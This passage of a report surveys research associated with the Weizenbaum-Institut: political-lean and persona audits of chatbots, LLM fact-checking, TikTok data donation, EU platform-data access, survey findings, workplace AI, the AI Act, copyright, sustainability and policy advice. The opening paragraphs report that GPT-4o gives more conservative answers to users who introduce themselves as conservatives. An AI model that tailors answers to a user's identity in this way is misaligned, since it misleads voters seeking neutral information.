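The effects of the "I am" and "You are" prompts differed by three or four points for the CDU-CSU, the Greens and the Left, more than the usual variation between runs. But "I am" had the larger effect for three parties and "You are" for the other three, so there is no sign that pleasing the user added to the effect.

The result does not rule out flattery, because two different causes can produce the same answers. A model might also take "I am Friedrich Merz" as a request to fill in the questionnaire on his behalf. The disagreement is partly about what "sycophantic" means. Some researchers use the word whenever a model's answers follow the user's views, regardless of the reason, and these models fit that definition. Whatever the cause, conservatives who introduce themselves to GPT-4o will probably get more conservative answers.

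Even with the persona of an AfD politician, GPT-3.5 gave answers that agreed more with the CDU-CSU and the FDP than with the AfD. The team found a similar gap on Character.ai, a commercial product where users chat with imitations of famous people. Its most popular version of the AfD leader Alice Weidel had 152,400 interactions by April 2025, but its answers agreed with her party's official positions only 58% of the time.

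The models were also poor at identifying the parties' positions. When the team asked how a party had answered a statement, accuracy was lowest for the SPD and the CDU-CSU, the two large parties of the centre. This may be a more serious fault than a leftward lean for voters who want information.

### Judging political claims

In *Fact-checking with Generative AI*, Kuznetsova, Vitulano and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models can tell true political statements from false ones. They gave 16,513 statements that professional journalists had already checked to ChatGPT 4, Google Gemini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 (70B) and Llama 3.1 (405B). They then sorted the statements by topic and used regression analysis to estimate how topic and model affected the verdicts on true, false and mixed statements.

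ChatGPT 4 and Gemini did best, but Kuznetsova and her co-authors call overall performance modest. The models recognised false statements better than other statements, especially on COVID-19, American political controversies and social issues. The researchers suggest that companies may have added safeguards on these sensitive topics.

That is possible, but a model that tends to call controversial statements false will also label most of the false ones correctly. To distinguish between these explanations, one would need to check how often the model rejects true statements on the same topics. The researchers also attribute weak results on some topics to gaps in the training data, which outsiders cannot inspect. And since fact-checkers publish their verdicts, a model may have seen some of the answers in training.

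*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) compared the verdicts of 15 models with those of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site that rates claims on a six-grade scale of truth. Models that relied on their own knowledge scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 out of 1, according to the Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. Reasoning and web search did not make the models reliable, while summaries of relevant fact-checks helped much more. The scoring is strict, though, and gives no credit for a grade next to the right one.

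Chatbots do much better on simpler questions about the news. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a February 2026 test in which a team put 150 multiple-choice questions a day, drawn from that day's BBC reports, to six chatbots for two weeks. The best scored about 95%, but accuracy fell sharply when a question contained a slightly false premise. This weakness matters for fact-checking because people who ask about a rumour often start from a false premise. In a 2026 trial, the British charity Full Fact found 39 major chatbot errors in five months of questions about false claims online. Several chatbots mistook an AI-generated picture of a broken aircraft window for a real photo.

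### TikTok feeds and the right to platform data

Researchers can start an audit of a chatbot with a list of questions. A TikTok feed is harder to test this way because every user gets a different one, which changes with what they watch. Researchers can set up artificial accounts, but these may not behave like real users.

For the federal election of February 2025, the institute therefore asked TikTok users for their data. The project, "Dein Feed, deine Wahl" (your feed, your choice), was a collaboration with journalists and the Data Donation Lab at the University of Zurich. According to DIZH's *Your Feed, Your Choice*, the researchers wanted to know which political content users saw before the election, which parties were most active and how political posts affect opinions. The method depends on European data protection law, which gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds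 about them. In a typical study, users request this copy, remove whatever they want to keep private and upload the rest.

The researchers thus learn what real people watched, without relying on their memory or on TikTok's cooperation. But the donors are volunteers who have to hear about the project, trust it and request a file, and people who care about politics are more likely to do all this. TikTok probably also shows them more politics. Suppose that interested users see 20 political videos a day and everyone else sees five. If 30% of all users but 70% of donors are interested, the true average is 9.5 videos a day, while the average among donors is 15.5.

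Adjusting the results for age and gender does not correct for differences in political interest, since interested and uninterested users can be the same age and gender. It would help to ask donors about their political interest and compare their answers with those of a random sample. Comparisons within the donated feeds, such as one party's share of all political videos, may be less biased, but they are still skewed if one party's supporters are more reluctant to donate.

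Researchers can also use Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act to request data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. For internal data, they need approval from a national regulator. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The research must also concern "systemic risks", for example to elections or public health. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

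The detailed rules on researchers' access to internal data came into force on 29 October 2025, eight months after the German election. Before that, data donations were one of the few ways to see what individual users had been shown. The right to public data is older, but platforms have been slow to honour it. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome. In December it fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers.

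The Weizenbaum-Institut counts access to platform data among its main themes for 2025. With the European New School of Digital Studies, it runs the DSA 40 Data Access Collaboratory, which collects researchers' experiences of applying for this data. Together, these can show which platforms refuse most often and on what grounds. Because platforms hold the data, researchers will still need donated files to help check whether what they receive under Article 40 is complete.

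### The Weizenbaum Panel

Since 2019 the institute and the Freie Universität have surveyed people in Germany by telephone every autumn. The survey, called the Weizenbaum Panel, covers German speakers aged 16 and over, and interviewers call the same people each year where possible. In autumn 2025 they spoke to 1,740 people for about half an hour each. About 73% had taken part the year before, and the rest were newly selected at random. The results have a margin of error of about three percentage points (Heger, Strippel and Emmer, 2026, *Weizenbaum Report 2026*).

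Thirty-seven percent of people view AI positively, up from 27% in 2023. The 2023 figure was a low point, down from 30% in 2022, so the rise over three years is seven points. The share with a negative view rose from 25% in 2022 to 32% in 2023 and has since fallen to 26%, about the same as in 2022.

Attitudes still differ a lot between groups. 55% of people with high incomes are positive, compared with 32% of women and 31% of people aged 65 or over. Since 2024, the share who are positive has risen by seven percentage points among women and six among older people. Heger and colleagues think this may be because AI is now reaching people who had little contact with it before.

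The survey also found more donating, volunteering and politically motivated shopping than in earlier years. Nearly 90% of people under 30 had come across hate or misinformation online. Some of the rise in participation may reflect who stays in the panel, because people who care about public life are probably more willing to keep answering the survey. The researchers adjust for education and for the balance of old and new participants, but these adjustments may not fully correct the bias.

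Unlike an audit, the Panel can show how common an attitude or experience is in the whole population. GPT-4o's leftward lean, for example, doesn't show how many voters ask it for advice or whether they follow it. But the Panel depends on what people notice and remember. When more of them report misinformation, it may have become more common, or they may be more alert to it or applying the word to news they dislike. An audit can compare a chatbot's answer with a known fact, and donated data can show which videos someone actually watched. To find out whether any of this content changes opinions, researchers would need experiments that randomly assign what people see.

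### Who tests AI systems, and for whom

In 2026 the institute began "Evaluating GenAI Evaluations", a project on who tests AI systems and for whom. Companies know most about their own models and can test them before release, but they choose which results to publish. Outsiders are freer to publish unfavourable results but have to work with whatever access they get. Perspective and Microsoft's service accepted so few queries per second that one part of Hartmann's audit took two weeks of continuous requests. Batzner and his co-authors want companies to set up separate access for researchers that includes details of how each model was trained.

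Whether a test result counts as good also depends on whom the test is for. On ToxiGen, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of harmless sentences but missed 75% of the hateful ones. A newspaper worried about deleting its readers' comments might accept that, but the people the hateful sentences describe probably would not.

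## Workplace, legal and ethical analysis, and advice to government

Researchers at the institute study what happens when an employer introduces AI and what the law should require of the companies that supply it. These questions cannot be answered by opinion surveys like the Weizenbaum Panel, so the researchers use workplace studies, laboratory studies and legal analysis. They take some of the results to ministries and parliaments.

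### Who has control when AI comes to work

In Germany, a works council, which employees elect to represent them, must agree before an employer introduces a system that can monitor their behaviour or performance. The council can also call in an outside expert to help it assess AI. How much control managers gain from AI therefore depends partly on what they negotiate with the council.

Martin Krzywdzinski and Philip Wotschack's group has surveyed managers and works councils about the introduction of AI. The Weizenbaum-Institut reports that the group completed a second wave in 2025 and used the 2024 wave to study why conflicts arise. Asking both sides helps because a works council may remember a dispute over a launch that a manager remembers as smooth. This comparison isn't possible at the many small firms that have no works council.

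The group also followed a large German industrial company over time as it introduced an AI assistant. Researchers can observe far more this way than with a questionnaire, including how people's use of the tool changes. The group presented its work to the company and held workshops there, which helped the firm but may have influenced what the group was studying.

*How team organization influences the ability to solve automation failures* (2025), by Krzywdzinski, Wotschack and two co-authors, describes a laboratory experiment on how a team's organisation affects its ability to bring together the knowledge it needs to solve such failures. Faults in highly automated production are hard to fix because workers rarely deal with them, and AI adds to the difficulty when nobody can see why it recommends something. The researchers emphasise the central role of communication and self-organisation.

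This gives employers a practical reason to leave teams some control. A company that uses AI to reduce discussion among its workers may save time on normal days but lose time when the system fails. Companies may not act on this, since laboratory teams have no jobs or bonuses at stake, and in a factory managers decide how much freedom a team gets.

AI can also influence managers' own decisions. Researchers at HU Berlin ran three experiments on whether people judge data differently when it is labelled "AI-generated" rather than "human-generated". If only the label changes, any difference in judgement must come from people's beliefs about AI, not from the quality of the data. In a related study, *Let's Be Realistic* (2025), Gonnermann-Müller, Sahling and Haase examined how decision-makers respond to AI recommendations in a complex management task.

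The institute's evidence on how generative AI is changing office work is mainly about how workers see the changes. Butollo, Haase and colleagues studied these views in *Generative AI and Changes to Knowledge Work* (2025), and the institute concludes that generative AI is devaluing much of the existing knowledge in jobs such as journalism, design and programming, while knowing how to use AI is quickly becoming more valuable. Workers can describe how their own tasks have changed, but they are less well placed to judge whether their profession is losing value. Researchers would need data on pay, hiring and the quality of the work to measure that.

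A newer project is about AI in personnel departments, where software may help select or assess staff. The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, a foundation linked to the German trade unions, is giving the institute 133,000 euros for it over two years. The researchers are studying how these systems affect the work of personnel staff, especially the mixed effects of making the systems more transparent. For example, details of how software scores people could help employees challenge a decision, but could also let managers watch the personnel staff more closely.

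### Academics as employers of data workers

University researchers also hire data workers through online platforms, often to label text or images. *Ethics of data work* (2025), by Yang, Strippel and colleagues, sets out principles for these academic clients. Researchers and data workers wrote the principles together after two workshops in autumn 2024. They also developed a tool that helps academics write clearer task instructions.

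Instructions are a sensible place to start, since data workers in the institute's other research complained of unclear rules and of bearing the cost of mistakes. Academics can improve their instructions without waiting for a platform to change its policies. But the principles are voluntary, and a researcher with a small grant has a reason to pay as little as possible. Universities and funders could make the principles more effective by requiring applicants to budget for fair pay.

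### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act is the EU regulation that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. It bans a few uses, such as most systems that infer employees' emotions at work, and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI system can be classed as high-risk either because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as a lift or a medical device, or because it serves a listed purpose, such as recruitment, exams, credit scoring or border control. Systems with a listed purpose are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for example because they only do a narrow preparatory task, but not if they profile people.

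Under the EU AI Act, a system's risk class depends more on its purpose than on its capability. Even a simple program that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk. A chatbot is not high-risk merely because it is powerful, although the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

Lawyers in Herbert Zech's group have studied the AI Act's rules on training data. In *Data Governance under the AI Act* (2025), Ossmann-Magiera and Markschies apply these rules to algorithmic bias and model collapse. Providers of high-risk systems must use data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible for the purpose. A system trained on a company's accurate hiring records might still learn to prefer men if the company mostly hired men in the past.

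Model collapse occurs when developers train successive generations of models on the output of earlier ones. Rare cases gradually disappear from the data, and the models' output becomes less varied and less accurate. The data rules for high-risk systems could help, because they require providers to examine where their data came from. But much of the machine-written text on the internet is used to train general-purpose models, whose providers have lighter duties. For example, they must publish a summary of their training content but do not have to show that it is representative.

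The law leaves much of the detail to technical standards. If a provider follows an official European standard, its system is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. For most purposes on the high-risk list, the provider then checks its own system, with no outside inspector. The committees that write the standards therefore decide much of what the law means in practice, and large companies can most easily pay staff to sit on them.

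*Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, a policy paper the institute published in November 2025, calls for stronger independent and participatory oversight. Wider participation would bring in people with different interests, such as patients or job applicants, but it could also slow down work on standards that were already late. Funding a few well-prepared public-interest representatives might work better than opening every committee to everyone.

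The delay has affected the law. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans have applied since February 2025, and its rules for new general-purpose models since August 2025. The duties for listed high-risk purposes were originally to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making both dates depend on when standards are available, with final deadlines of December 2027 and August 2028. Germany's digital industry association, the BVDW, welcomed the plan to amend the Act in its *Stellungnahme zum Vorschlag der Europäischen Kommission für eine digitale Omnibus-Verordnung über KI* (2026).

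### Rights over data and creative work

Another EU law, the Data Act, sets rules on who may use the data that connected devices produce. A farmer with a networked tractor, for example, can obtain the data it generates and have it passed to an independent repair shop. In March 2025 Baumer, Markschies, Zech and other colleagues published the institute's comments on the German bill to implement this law. On the economic side, Schneidemesser and Butollo's *Unravelling the role of data in industrial value chains* (2025) examines the control of data among industrial firms. A legal right to data may do little for a small supplier that cannot afford to analyse the data or fears upsetting its largest customer.

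The harder dispute over generative AI is about copyright. In *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* (2025), Cooper, Martens and colleagues describe an "AI copyright conundrum" with problems on both the input and output sides.

Developers copy huge numbers of books, pictures and songs to train a model. EU law allows companies to copy works for automated analysis if they can lawfully access them, unless the owner has reserved the rights. Research organisations can do so for scientific purposes even if the owner objects. Lawmakers agreed these exceptions in 2019, and rights holders dispute how far they cover the training of generative models.

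Both simple solutions have economic drawbacks. If developers can use everything for free, writers and artists may earn less and produce less, which would eventually leave developers with less new human work to train on. If developers need a licence for every work, only the richest may be able to negotiate with thousands of owners. A collective licence, under which one body collects and distributes the fees, would reduce the number of negotiations, but somebody would still have to decide how much each work contributed to the model.

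A model's output may reproduce a protected work or closely resemble one. Copyright protects a particular expression, not a general style, so a new song in a famous band's style is usually lawful, while a copy of the band's lyrics is not. Output that no human has creatively shaped generally has no copyright of its own in the EU, so competitors may be free to copy it.

In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case about nine German songs. It held that the company's models stored the lyrics in a form that counted as copying, and that the chatbot infringed copyright again when it repeated them to users. On this view, a developer cannot solve the whole problem by filtering what its chatbot writes, because the model itself may already contain an unlawful copy.

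### Whether AI can be sustainable

In 2024 Rainer Rehak, of André Ullrich's group, published the article *On the (im)possibility of sustainable artificial intelligence*. In November 2025 he gave a talk in Vienna with a blunter title, *Catastrophic Computation: On the Impossibility of Sustainable Artificial Intelligence*. According to the institute's summary, the talk dealt with basic structural problems in present AI systems, so the claim applies to the way companies build and use AI today, not to every possible form of AI.

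Even this narrower claim needs more than evidence that data centres use a lot of electricity and water, because an industry can reduce its use of both. It also needs evidence that efficiency gains will not reduce total use, and that AI does not save enough elsewhere to offset its own footprint.

The first of these points is plausible. If the energy needed for one AI task falls by 90% while the number of tasks rises fifteenfold, total energy use goes up by half. Cheaper computing encourages companies to add AI to more products, so better chips alone may not solve the problem. But a carbon price, a cap on emissions or a shortage of grid connections could limit total energy use, and cleaner electricity would reduce the emissions from each task.

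The second point is harder to defend in general. Once trained, AI weather models can produce a forecast with far less energy than a conventional simulation. AI can also help detect illegal logging in satellite images or reduce a building's energy use. In such cases it replaces something more wasteful or makes a useful task possible. Critics can reply that these uses may be a small part of the industry, and that the same tools help companies find oil or sell more goods. This is a good argument against crediting the whole industry with the savings of its best applications, but it does not show that those applications are unsustainable.

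Ullrich's group partly accepts this distinction. Rehak, Ullrich and others have developed a grid for assessing the social effects of AI in Earth observation, which would have little purpose if every use deserved the same verdict. Ullrich has also argued for "small AI", modest systems that communities can run and shape themselves. If such systems can be sustainable, the main problems are scale, ownership and purpose.

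The group's other objection is political. In *Dreaming of AI* (2024), Zehner and Ullrich examined the common assumption that AI is a means of protecting the environment. According to the Weizenbaum-Institut's *Jahresbericht 2024*, they concluded that unquestioned investment in AI narrows the political imagination. For instance, a city that spends its climate budget on traffic-prediction software may give less thought to bus lanes. This argument would still matter if AI ran entirely on renewable power, because AI would still take money and attention from other measures.

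### Schools and emergency warnings

The institute's education researchers have described ten roles that ChatGPT can play in secondary teaching, from a teacher's point of view. Its security group surveyed experts on their hopes and concerns about the use of AI in weather warnings. Thomas Kox, who helps lead the security group, also co-wrote a 2025 report on AI in emergencies for the European Commission's scientific advice service.

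### How the research reaches government

The institute's researchers advise governments in writing, at hearings and in private. In 2025 they produced 17 policy papers, discussion papers and expert opinions. Twenty-four researchers contributed to a paper on digital policy for that year's federal election. In another paper, *Big Tech kontra Gemeinwohl* (2025), Butollo and Görnemann recommended ways to direct AI development more towards the common good.

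The clearest example of research reaching a parliament is in North Rhine-Westphalia. Krzywdzinski wrote an expert opinion on work and training for the state parliament's commission of inquiry on AI and took part in its hearing on 19 September 2025. The subject was close to his own research, and the commission had a formal reason to consider what he wrote.

Researchers also met politicians and officials less formally, at three parliamentary breakfasts the institute held in 2025. The first, in Potsdam, dealt with work and education and had about 13 guests. The second, in Berlin, had 13, most of them employees of Bundestag members. The third, on disinformation and propaganda, had 15, including several members of the Bundestag. The institute also lists one-to-one talks that year with six Bundestag members, five Social Democrats and one Green. Two state secretaries from the research ministry visited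 the institute, one in February 2025 and one in September.

The institute and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation, run a series of discussions on the AI Act. The series probably reached more of the people who have to apply the law. Its six sessions in 2025 were for up to 90 officials each and covered standards, supervision, generative AI and the use of the Act in public administration.

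Some researchers also serve on or advise official bodies. In September 2025 Annika Baumann joined a federal expert commission on protecting children and young people in the digital world. Rehak is on the steering committee for a cybersecurity dialogue at the Federal Office for Information Security, and Kox advises the federal civil protection agency on how people behave in crises. These roles give researchers repeated contact with officials, but a committee member may have little effect on its conclusions.

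### The German AI bill

Germany's law to implement the AI Act is a good test of how far this influence can be traced. EU countries had to name their supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025. Germany missed the deadline, and the draft law from the digital ministry (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung), *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), is dated 11 September. In October the institute responded with a policy paper, *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689*. In November the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, met a network of digitalisation institutes that includes the Weizenbaum Institute.

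Many other groups were advising the government at the same time. Sombetzki (2025) wrote *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung* for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions. She asked for independent supervision of high-risk AI in sensitive areas of government and a compulsory public register of the AI that federal authorities use. The KI Bundesverband (2026), which represents AI companies, praised the plan for a central contact point at the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, but asked for changes to avoid bureaucracy.

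The Bundestag's digital committee held a public hearing on the bill on 23 March 2026. Parliamentary groups proposed the experts, according to the Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen, Interessenvertreter und anderen Auskunftspersonen* (2026). Sombetzki of AlgorithmWatch submitted a statement, having also submitted one to the ministry's consultation. The national consumer federation, vzbv, called for supervisors to take account of consumers in its submission, *Verbraucher:innen bei KI-Aufsicht berücksichtigen!* (2026), and the federal cybersecurity office submitted a statement welcoming the bill.

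The Bundestag scheduled the final vote for 11 June 2026 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*). That day, in *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), the industry association Bitkom welcomed the choice of the Bundesnetzagentur as the central authority, working with other agencies. This choice cannot be credited to the institute's October statement, because the ministry had already given the regulator the leading role in its September draft.

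A later change that matched the institute's advice would be weak evidence of influence if other groups had asked for the same thing. Stronger evidence would be an unusual proposal that appeared first in the institute's paper and then in the bill, or an official's confirmation that an idea came from the institute. The Science Council found that politicians and officials value the institute's advice, but that does not show that they changed this law because of it.
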